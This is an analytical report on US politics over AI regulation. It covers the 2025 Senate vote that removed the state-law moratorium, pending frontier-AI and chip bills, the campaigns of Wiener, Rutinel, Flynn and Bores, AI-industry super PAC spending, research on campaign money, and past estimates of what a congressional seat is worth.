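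Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had to rewrite the clause to satisfy the rules of budget reconciliation. He tied the ban to federal money for broadband, so that states wanting a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents argued that the wording also put a $42 billion programme at risk.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about musicians and children. In 2024 her state had banned using AI to imitate people's voices without permission. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and people's voices and likenesses. However, the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said companies would use this phrase to challenge almost any law.

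Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in proposing an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 early on 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls Blackburn instrumental in defeating the moratorium. We can't judge that claim from the final count, because Cruz and his allies switched sides once they were going to lose. A more useful question is what would have happened if she had kept to the compromise.

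Deleting the clause required 51 votes, and Democrats had 47. Susan Collins of Maine had cosponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had publicly opposed the moratorium. With those two and Blackburn, Democrats would have been one vote short. Without Blackburn, they would have needed two more Republicans. They might have found two, since several other Republicans had doubts and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium. The House could also have stopped the clause, because Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she would vote against the final bill if the clause stayed in, and Republicans had very few votes to spare.

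Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compromise had a 40% chance of becoming law with Blackburn's support and a 5% chance after she withdrew it. Her decision then reduced the chance by 35 percentage points, and few senators ever have so much influence on a question of this size. Much of the effect probably came from Blackburn herself rather than from the state she represents, because Bill Hagerty, Tennessee's other Republican senator, would have heard the same complaints from the music industry but did not lead opposition to the compromise.

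There are two reasons not to overstate Blackburn's effect. First, on Cruz's reading of his own clause, states could have kept their AI laws by turning down the federal money. California might have done so and passed SB 53 in September 2025 anyway. Second, preemption failed again in December 2025, when Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill, so the opposition did not depend on Blackburn alone.

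Blackburn's example also weakens the case for electing experts on catastrophic risk. She did more than almost any other member of Congress to preserve state laws on frontier AI, but her main aim was to protect singers and children.

### Preemption since the moratorium

In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. Several parts of the order had stalled by May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

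In March, the White House asked Congress for a law preempting state AI regulation, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Republican leaders planned to attach the measure to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, but Congress has not enacted preemption.

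In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that existing federal rules override state laws like Colorado's. EPIC argued that the commission has no power to override state laws. Colorado had by then repealed the law that the commission singled out (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The state rewrote its act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

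By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state safety laws. The executive order may still have influenced states that wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

### Bills in Congress on frontier AI and chips

Members of Congress have written many AI bills, but few have got past a committee. The table lists some of the main bills on the most capable models or the chips used to train them.

| Bill | Main authors | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
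|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D), Senate | Require developers to submit advanced models for government testing before release | Introduced September 2025; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), House | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, and limit state laws on the same subjects | Introduced July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
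| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks (R) and Elizabeth Warren (D), Senate | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill; negotiators removed it |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D), House; Tom Cotton (R), Senate | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | Under discussion for the 2026 defence bill |
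| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (R), House | Restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China | Approved in committee in January 2026; under discussion for the defence bill |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the strictest of these on AI companies. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and a company that released a model without taking part could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, who favours light regulation. Having sponsors from both parties did not help much when neither sponsor controlled the committee.

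The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have made large developers hire independent auditors every six months, which none of the three state laws requires. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills so it would not have to go through as many as eight committees at once.

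Eleven of these bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules were in the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

The November election changed the negotiations. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. He may be the best-informed Republican on the subject, but from January he will be in the minority and won't control the agenda. Any of these bills not passed by early January will lapse.

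Chip controls have better prospects in the short term. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, argued in 2025 that the technology to track exported chips largely existed already. But Cotton, who has no such background, introduced a similar bill in the Senate at about the same time, so the idea would probably have reached Congress without Foster.

These bills gained momentum in November 2026 after a scandal over ties between the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. As with the pandemic laws, members could respond quickly because they already had drafts. The bills could still fail, however. The GAIN AI Act reached final negotiations in 2025 before leaders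 dropped it.

### What awaits Wiener and Rutinel

Wiener and Rutinel will join a House with at least 259 Democrats, 41 more than the party needs for a majority. Neither can therefore gain much by withholding a vote, whereas Joe Manchin did in an evenly divided Senate.

Even with this margin, Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Passing a strong AI law therefore requires either Trump's consent or a much broader coalition than either man needed in his state legislature.

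On 3 December, Wiener called for "very strong action" within the first 100 days, according to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. He wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones with little human involvement, until strong safeguards exist. He also wants to create a regulator and cap the computing power that companies use for research and training. Trahan's revised bill, the leading House proposal, is far weaker and would require only disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

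How much Wiener can change may depend largely on his committee. He hopes to join a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Brien McMahon and Richard Burr both gained influence through new committees, though each was the chair. In October, Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is easier to join but can't send bills to the floor.

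Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, doubts that Wiener's record guarantees him power as a freshman in Congress. His effect on votes may also be small, because the Democrat he beat would probably have voted with the party on AI much as he will. The two may differ more in how they would draft bills, because Wiener has spent three years learning which clauses companies fight hardest and which ones a reluctant governor will sign.

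His move also has a downside. Wiener thought that audits might return in January, when California will have a new governor, but he will no longer be in the state Senate to propose them. Term limits would have forced him out in 2028 anyway, so California is losing at most two years of his work. But a state law could have had a good chance of passing in those years, and a federal law is unlikely to.

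Rutinel's position is less secure. He won Colorado's 8th district, a competitive seat, and will need to win again in 2028 before seniority can help him. Yadira Caraveo, who sponsored an earlier DNA screening bill, lost the same seat in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. Voters there don't seem to mind, since 84% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats wanted a federal agency to oversee AI in a survey reported in Colorado Politics' *New survey finds Colorado voters in the 8th Congressional District* (2026). However, people can favour an agency without caring much about it.

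Both men could help settle who decides whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one, which Trahan's outline leaves open. If courts decide, companies could keep a state law in litigation for years. Wiener wrote a law that the outline's wording might preserve or override, and Rutinel saw xAI and the Justice Department challenge one of his in court. Few new members will know the problem as well. Wiener and Rutinel will probably matter less in stopping another broad moratorium, because a House with 259 Democrats would likely reject one even without them.

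## What does it take to put an informed candidate in a seat?

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel won their seats after serving in state legislatures, with help from a group that wants stricter AI rules. Carrick Flynn and Alex Bores lost their primaries despite each having more than $12 million in outside support. Flynn's side spent far more than anyone else's. In Bores's race the two sides spent about the same, so his defeat is weaker evidence of what money can do.

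### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Oregon gained a House seat after the 2020 census, so Flynn did not have to beat an incumbent. He was one of nine Democrats in the primary. He had grown up in the area but moved back only in 2020, and he had never held office. His main backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave large sums to effective altruist causes. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put all spending on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, including more than $11 million from Bankman-Fried's super PAC. Outside groups spent about $1.7 million to help Andrea Salinas, the state legislator who won.

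In February 2022, several of Flynn's supporters estimated on a forum for effective altruists that he had a 20% to 40% chance of winning. A commenter who follows elections closely guessed 5%, because few voters knew Flynn and he had no government experience. By the last week, the forecasting site Metaculus put his chance at 47%, and a poll showed him with 14% of the vote to Salinas's 18%. But the same poll found that 26% of voters had an unfavourable view of Flynn, compared with 7% for Salinas.

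In the final count, Salinas had 26,101 votes (36.8%) and Flynn had 13,052 (18.4%), according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. Eight days after the election, Willamette Week published its calculation that the spending came to $1,217 per vote for Flynn and $101 per vote for Salinas. Dividing $14 million by Flynn's final vote count gives about $1,070 per vote.

*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a supporter's review of the campaign, argues that people misread the forecasts. Odds near 50% can mean that a race will be close, or only that nobody knows who will win. There were few polls and most voters hadn't settled on either leading candidate, so the odds were better read as uncertainty about the winner. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to help, because a few hundred extra votes change the result only in a close race.

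Accounts of the defeat mostly agree on the causes. Flynn had few allies in local politics, and according to Willamette Week he never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. He upset environmentalists by criticizing efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reports that he had voted in only two of the past 30 elections and mentions one local who took him for a Russian bot. A Democratic organizer from the district, replying to the supporter's review, recalled seeing three Flynn ads in an hour of television and said that voters still didn't know what he had done or stood for. The organizer counted fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, and more than 750 to Salinas.

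Salinas had represented Lake Oswego in the state legislature for five years. Her supporters included Senator Elizabeth Warren and Oregon's largest union (Stites and Brynelson, 2022, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*). She was also lucky that her ad on abortion rights was running when someone leaked the Supreme Court's draft decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*.

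Other candidates' results suggest that inexperience hurt Flynn more than the source of his money did. Bankman-Fried also spent $1 million to $2 million on each of several more experienced candidates elsewhere. Their opponents called them tools of the crypto industry too, but the supporter's review reports that several had won or were very likely to win. Two of Flynn's rivals in Oregon spent crypto fortunes of their own and finished third and sixth. Money may work best for candidates whom local people already trust, though the experienced candidates might have won without it.

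The same review guesses that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they dedicated themselves to their local communities and practised public speaking. This seems far too optimistic. The main evidence is that Flynn came second out of nine despite his handicaps, but the organizer thought Flynn would have lost by more in a smaller field, because the better-qualified candidates split the vote.

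### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district where the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly and promised to regulate AI in Washington too. His main rival was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring incumbent. Bores had strong union support, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026), but most of the party establishment backed Lasher, including Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul. On 23 June 2026 Lasher won by 39.1% to 35.0%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

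Super PACs that favour stricter AI rules spent about $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that favours light national AI rules. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The sources agree on the $8 million, but their totals for Bores's side differ, mostly because they include different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives $13 million for Public First, a network funded partly by Anthropic. City & State's $18 million also includes other super PACs, among them one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. In November, NDTV Profit put Public First's spending on Bores at $15 million. That may be slightly high, since Citation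 Needed's *Networks* found in July that Public First had reported spending $15.6 million in support of Democrats, including others besides Bores.

Election filings can account for most of the money. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that Public First's committee for Democratic candidates had spent $3.9 million on the race by 9 June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker of such filings, puts the committee's total at $10.8 million by 22 June. A second super PAC had spent $1.7 million by 10 June (Dream NYC (2026)), and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1.9 million from a third, You Can Push Back. The latest figures for the three groups total $14.4 million. The second and third groups had about two weeks left to spend more, so a final total of $18 million or $19 million is plausible.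 The unsigned tracker also lists $18.9 million as the most that AI groups spent on one candidate, but that figure combines the $10.8 million spent for Bores with $8.1 million spent against him.

Almost two-thirds of the Jobs and Democracy money arrived in the last two weeks, when many voters had probably made up their minds. According to Transformer, the committee had spent $18.5 million on all races by December, more than half of it on the Bores race.

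These totals leave out Lasher's biggest backer, a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS. With that money included, outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher. The race therefore can't show what $19 million would do for a candidate whose rival has much less.

Polls don't settle the question either. In March, Public First and Leading the Future each gave Transformer a poll, and only Public First's showed Bores ahead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores over his past work at Palantir, a data company with contracts with the immigration authorities, rather than over AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Bores replied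 that he had left the company because of its work for those authorities.

### How different was Lasher?

The winner, Lasher, was another Democrat who favoured regulating AI. He had co-sponsored Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg writes that Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

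Lasher and Bores are probably less alike than that suggests. Lasher co-sponsored the bill, which only required signing his name, while Bores led the work on it in the Assembly and became the industry's main target. In his speech, Lasher said his top two priorities in Congress were reviving the Democratic Party and helping it stand up to President Trump. His remarks on AI concerned familiar harms rather than catastrophes. He may vote for every safety bill that Bores would have supported, but he seems much less likely to champion them.

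So the $19 million could have changed which member worked hardest on AI and perhaps what some bills said, but very few votes. The money would have affected policy more in a race where the likely winner opposed safety rules. Flynn's supporters in Oregon were unknowingly in a similar position, since his opponent, Salinas, later got a DNA screening bill through the House.

### What campaign money buys

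Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners, so this correlation exaggerates the effect of money. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) reduced this bias by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Comparing their contests removes the effect of anything that stayed the same about the candidates and the district. He found that an extra $100,000, worth roughly $250,000 today, raised a candidate's vote share by at most about a third of a percentage point. In *Freakonomics*, he and Stephen Dubner later wrote that a losing candidate who doubled her spending could expect to shift only about 1% of the vote.

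Levitt's method can't fully separate the effect of money from the effect of being a better candidate, because donors may give more to both sides if a challenger looks stronger the second time. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters hear from a campaign. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined the results of 49 such experiments, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact months before the election did persuade some voters, but the effect faded.

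Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising does change votes. They studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different numbers of ads. The effect was much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races, but even candidates for lower offices needed a very large advantage in the number of ads to gain a point or two. These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments, because thousands of ads might move the vote by a point even if a single mailing has no measurable effect.

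Most of this evidence comes from general elections, where voters can rely on party labels. An informed candidate usually has to win a primary first. Money should matter more there, especially for open seats, because all the candidates belong to the same party, many voters have heard of none of them, and few people vote. Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries.

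Adam Bonica (2017) found that early fundraising strongly predicted who would win a primary. After Flynn lost, one of his supporters used a graph from that study to estimate that a candidate with Flynn's share of the money would normally have won about 85% of the time. But a candidate who raises a lot from many donors usually has many supporters already. Most of Flynn's money came from one man, so voters and local leaders could learn very little from it about his support.

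### From dollars to a chance of winning

Suppose that Adams, the legislator in the earlier examples, is running in her first primary, for an open seat, against one main rival. Polls put her 4 points behind. Primary polls are often badly wrong, so suppose that the final gap between the candidates differs from the expected one by a typical 10 points (the standard deviation), and that these errors follow a bell curve. Her chance of winning is then:

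**chance of winning = Φ(expected lead ÷ 10)**

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Her expected lead is −4, and Φ(−0.4) is about 34%.

Suppose also that each time Adams's side doubles its spending, 2% of the vote moves from her rival to her. That is twice Levitt and Dubner's figure, because this race is a primary. Each doubling improves her expected lead by 4 points, since the rival loses what she gains. The table shows the effect of another $1 million from three starting points.

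| Starting position | Already spent | Chance before | Chance after another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | $1 million | 34% | 50% |
| 4 points behind | $15 million | 34% | 36% |
| 20 points behind | $1 million | 2% | 5% |

The same $1 million adds about 16 percentage points in the first race, 1.4 in the second and 3 in the third. A donor therefore does best by giving early to a candidate who is short of money and has a realistic chance of winning. If the rival's supporters respond by doubling their spending, the gain may disappear.

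This model fails for very large sums. It implies that increasing spending from $1 million to $16 million, which is four doublings, would turn Adams's 4-point deficit into a 12-point lead and give Adams an 88% chance of winning. But Flynn lost by 18 points even though his side spent $14 million. Either he started much further behind than Adams, or the last several million had almost no effect. Some of the spending may even have lost him votes, given how many people disliked him by the end.

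Flynn's supporters disagreed widely about what a donation could do. An early appeal assumed that reaching $1 million quickly would save him 250 hours of fundraising, and that this time would increase his chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. After the defeat, another commenter guessed that each $1 million in such an expensive race had increased his chance by only about 0.2 points. Both estimates could have been reasonable for their circumstances, because the appeal appeared before Bankman-Fried's super PAC entered the race.

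The early donors also gave to the campaign itself, which can hire staff and pays less than a super PAC for television time. But the law limited each person to $2,900 for the 2022 primary, so a candidate needed hundreds of donors to raise $1 million this way.

### The AI super PACs in November 2026

Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published these totals. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate (85%, compared with 59% for Public First) doesn't show that it spent its money better.

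Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 winners (39.2 + 4) even if its money has no effect. To measure the effect, we would have to know how many of the 48 candidates would have won without the group's money.

The primaries also don't show that AI money decided the results. The unsigned tracker called 19 May a "clean sweep" for candidates backed by AI money. Among them, Andy Barr won the Republican primary for a Senate seat in Kentucky by 64% to 28%, and Val Hoyle, a sitting House member from Oregon, won hers with 78%. AI groups had spent a few hundred thousand dollars on each candidate, too little to explain such margins.

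Close races are more informative. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of the candidates Public First helped most, narrowly won her primary, so the money may well have saved her seat. But her opponent was a progressive who might also have supported strict AI rules. Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% with 57% of ballots counted, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi's San Francisco seat in US midterms*. He probably didn't owe that lead to Public First.

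Losses are hard to interpret too, because a group may spend most on candidates who are at risk of losing. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina. A large national swing to the Democrats also affected many of the results.

A group may have good reason to support candidates who would win anyway, if it wants their attention afterwards more than it wants to change who holds the seat. That attention is particularly useful to Leading the Future, because a few friendly members can help block or weaken a bill. But politicians don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

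### Deterring other politicians

Money can also influence politicians who aren't in the race. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that, with its affiliates, spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Its side won 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants stricter AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared of AI companies doing the same.

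Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both AI networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would support those politicians. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million to back its threat at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

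If the attacks on Bores made 20 other legislators each 5 percentage points less likely to sponsor an AI safety bill, the attacks would have prevented one bill on average (20 × 0.05). That loss could matter more than whether Bores or Lasher represents Manhattan, but it wouldn't appear in the election results.

So far there is little evidence that the attacks deterred candidates. Lasher kept his position on AI. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI bill, won his race for the state Senate after criticizing the super PACs' money, and said he would keep working on AI, according to Axios. Two of Leading the Future's donors also pulled back. After a backlash from OpenAI's employees over the Bores race, Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give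 again.

Public opinion may also have weakened the super PACs' threat. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, so politicians may now fear voters more than super PACs. Still, we hear mostly from legislators who defy the super PACs, because those who quietly drop an idea don't tell reporters.

### When the money becomes the story

Being attacked can make a candidate famous. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said early in the race that Leading the Future's openness about its motives had been "nothing but a benefit so far". Calvin is not neutral, and Bores also had $19 million in support, so we can't tell how much of his rise came from the attacks.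 The fame probably helped him more with donors than with voters. City & State (2026) found in February that only 12% of his donations had come from the district, and voters ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in a survey that Rogelberg cites.

For Flynn, the attention was mostly harmful. The House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, joined Bankman-Fried's super PAC in supporting him, and six of his rivals jointly condemned its support, as OPB (2022) reported. Outside money then dominated coverage of the race. One rival's campaign manager told Willamette Week that the spending had turned the election into a referendum on Flynn. Lasher was also able to make outside money an issue against his opponents, even though he had $10 million of it himself.

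The critics of Flynn's campaign had feared that it would make effective altruism a target. According to the supporter's review, that mostly didn't happen during the race, because Flynn's opponents found it easier to attack his crypto connection, inexperience and voting record. But the risk continued after the election. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had spent $11 million to elect Flynn, who would have entered Congress in January 2023 if he had won.

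## How have people estimated what a seat is worth?

The value of a seat is the expected worth of the policy changes that follow from one person holding it instead of whoever would otherwise hold it. Donors need to know this as well as how much their money would improve a candidate's chances. Several people have estimated it, usually to persuade others to donate or run for office. They all multiply something very large, such as a national budget, by a small chance or a small share of influence. Budget figures are public, but the small numbers are mostly guesses.

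### A share of the British budget

One of the earliest estimates is 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, from 2014. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. It made the estimate for a student of philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) at Oxford, a course that many British politicians have taken. The main calculation is:

**1/300 × 1/16 × £720 billion = £150 million**

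The 1/300 is one committed graduate's share of MPs' and ministers' total influence. The 1/16 is the share of public spending they control, and £720 billion was the government's 2013 budget. 80,000 Hours then cut the total to between £7.5 million and £75 million, because a politician can't direct public money as freely as a philanthropist can direct their own.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
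|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Data on who holds office (5% of MPs, 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet), weighted by judgement |
| One committed graduate's share of their year's influence | 1/50 | About 200 British students a year, of whom a fifth to a third seemed to want political careers |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
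| Policy's share of influence on spending | 1/2 | Judgement |
| Annual public spending | £720 billion | Data |
| Discount for goals that few other politicians share | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Discount for very specific goals | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |

80,000 Hours got the 1/8 by halving politicians' influence three times, to allow for voters, for other people in party politics, and for civil servants and regulators. It relied mainly on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. If each of the three factors were a third instead of a half, and policy determined only a third of spending, the estimate would fall from £150 million to about £30 million.

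The £150 million covers a whole career, even though the budget is for one year. Each year has one new budget and one new class of graduates, so dividing a year's spending by the number of graduates that year gives the average per graduate over a whole career.

The estimate also accounts for the fact that the graduate will probably never win a seat, so holding one is worth much more. 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?*, from 2012, put the odds of becoming an MP at about 1 in 125 for all PPE graduates and as high as 1 in 3 for the best-placed students. If a committed graduate's odds are 1 in 30, an invented figure between those two, the discounted estimate implies that each graduate who becomes an MP redirects between £225 million and £2.25 billion over a career.

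80,000 Hours said its estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more, and expected the figures to fall with further research. It also noted that redirected money would have done some good in its original use. If the new use is three times as valuable, only two-thirds of that value is a gain.

### The $65 billion case for Carrick Flynn

Andrew Snyder-Beattie made a shorter calculation for Carrick Flynn's campaign in early 2022. He led grantmaking on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, and Flynn was a close friend of his. He expected Flynn to change little as a junior member. But he thought the seat would be worth a lot even if it added only a 1-in-500 chance of eventually getting something like the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress:

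**1/500 × $65 billion = $130 million**

A 1-in-500 chance of $65 billion is worth less than a certain $130 million, because the first few hundred million dollars would go to the most useful projects. Snyder-Beattie thought this reduced the value by a factor of ten at most. He said he would prefer that chance to a certain $10 million of extra spending.

Snyder-Beattie then worked out how much good Flynn would have to do in Congress to justify a donation. If $1 million raised Flynn's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, donors were in effect paying $50 million for the seat ($1 million ÷ 0.02), so they should give if they thought Flynn would do more good in Congress than $50 million of other donations. He thought this test was easy to pass because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, about 100,000 times as much.

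The required value is harder to reach if the pandemic plan is the only benefit. The plan is worth $130 million with no discount, which is enough, but $13 million with the full tenfold discount, which isn't. The required value also depends on how much spending raises a candidate's chance of winning a primary. If $1 million adds 0.2 percentage points, as Stein-Perlman guessed in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022), the seat would have to be worth $500 million.

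Another supporter, who stayed anonymous, started from the whole budget, as 80,000 Hours had. The supporter assumed that the House had a quarter of all influence over federal spending and that its members shared this equally, which gave Flynn 1/1,740 of the total. Congress would allocate about $3.2 trillion of discretionary spending over two years, so Flynn's share was $1.8 billion. If only a tenth of that went to projects as good as those a large foundation would fund, each dollar donated would still produce about $5 of such spending.

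The same supporter guessed that Flynn might raise the chance of a $30 billion pandemic bill by 10 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion in expectation. Snyder-Beattie's figure was $130 million. Both wanted Flynn to win and were thinking about the same policy, but the supporter put Flynn's effect on its chances 50 times as high as Snyder-Beattie did.

### Estimates for Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

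Eric Neyman measured the value of a seat in a different unit. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, which he published on the day Bores announced his campaign in October 2025, he estimated how much Bores would reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential:

**5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000**

The 5% is Neyman's estimate of how much existential risk depends on whether the US government's decisions about AI are generally wise or unwise. He assigns Congress 10% of the government's importance on AI, and guesses that having Bores there would make Congress 2% better. He doubles the result because he expects about half of Bores's influence to come from outside Congress, for example in a later cabinet job. Neyman estimated that Bores, if he won the House seat, would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4%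 of getting a cabinet-level post, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president.

Neyman also estimated that $85,000 given on the first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He started from a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes and a cost of $300 per extra vote, then adjusted for the advantages of early money and for attacks by super PACs. At that rate, 100 percentage points, or one whole seat, would cost $8.5 million. Neyman thought the same money could instead create about ten new careers in AI governance, which he considered substantially less valuable than having Bores in Congress.

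If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, lowering its probability by 1 in 5,000 would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, at about $5 each. Either this spending was one of the best uses of money in the world, or at least one of the inputs was far too high.

Other people mostly checked the cost of winning the seat. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) recalculated Neyman's estimate of this cost using a range for most inputs. His 50% interval for the cost of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000 for first-day donations. Dickens noted that the cost that matters is that of preventing a catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate. Neyman had said that the seat's value affected the result as much as the cost of winning it, and that he was much less sure of the value.

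In December 2025, Neyman wrote that giving to Bores was about 25 times as effective as giving to a standard AI safety charity. For donors who cared only about preventing AI from taking control, he put it at ten times. Much of the value he saw in Bores therefore came from his belief that honest and competent politicians would also handle advanced AI better if it stayed under human control.

By April 2026, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, but thought money was achieving less. He estimated in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that $3,500 would now raise that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or roughly $300,000 to $350,000 per point. He thought the seat had become more valuable, partly because a win would make other politicians less afraid of Leading the Future. The group's attacks had also made Bores well known, so Neyman expected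 House Democrats to listen to him on AI even in his first term.

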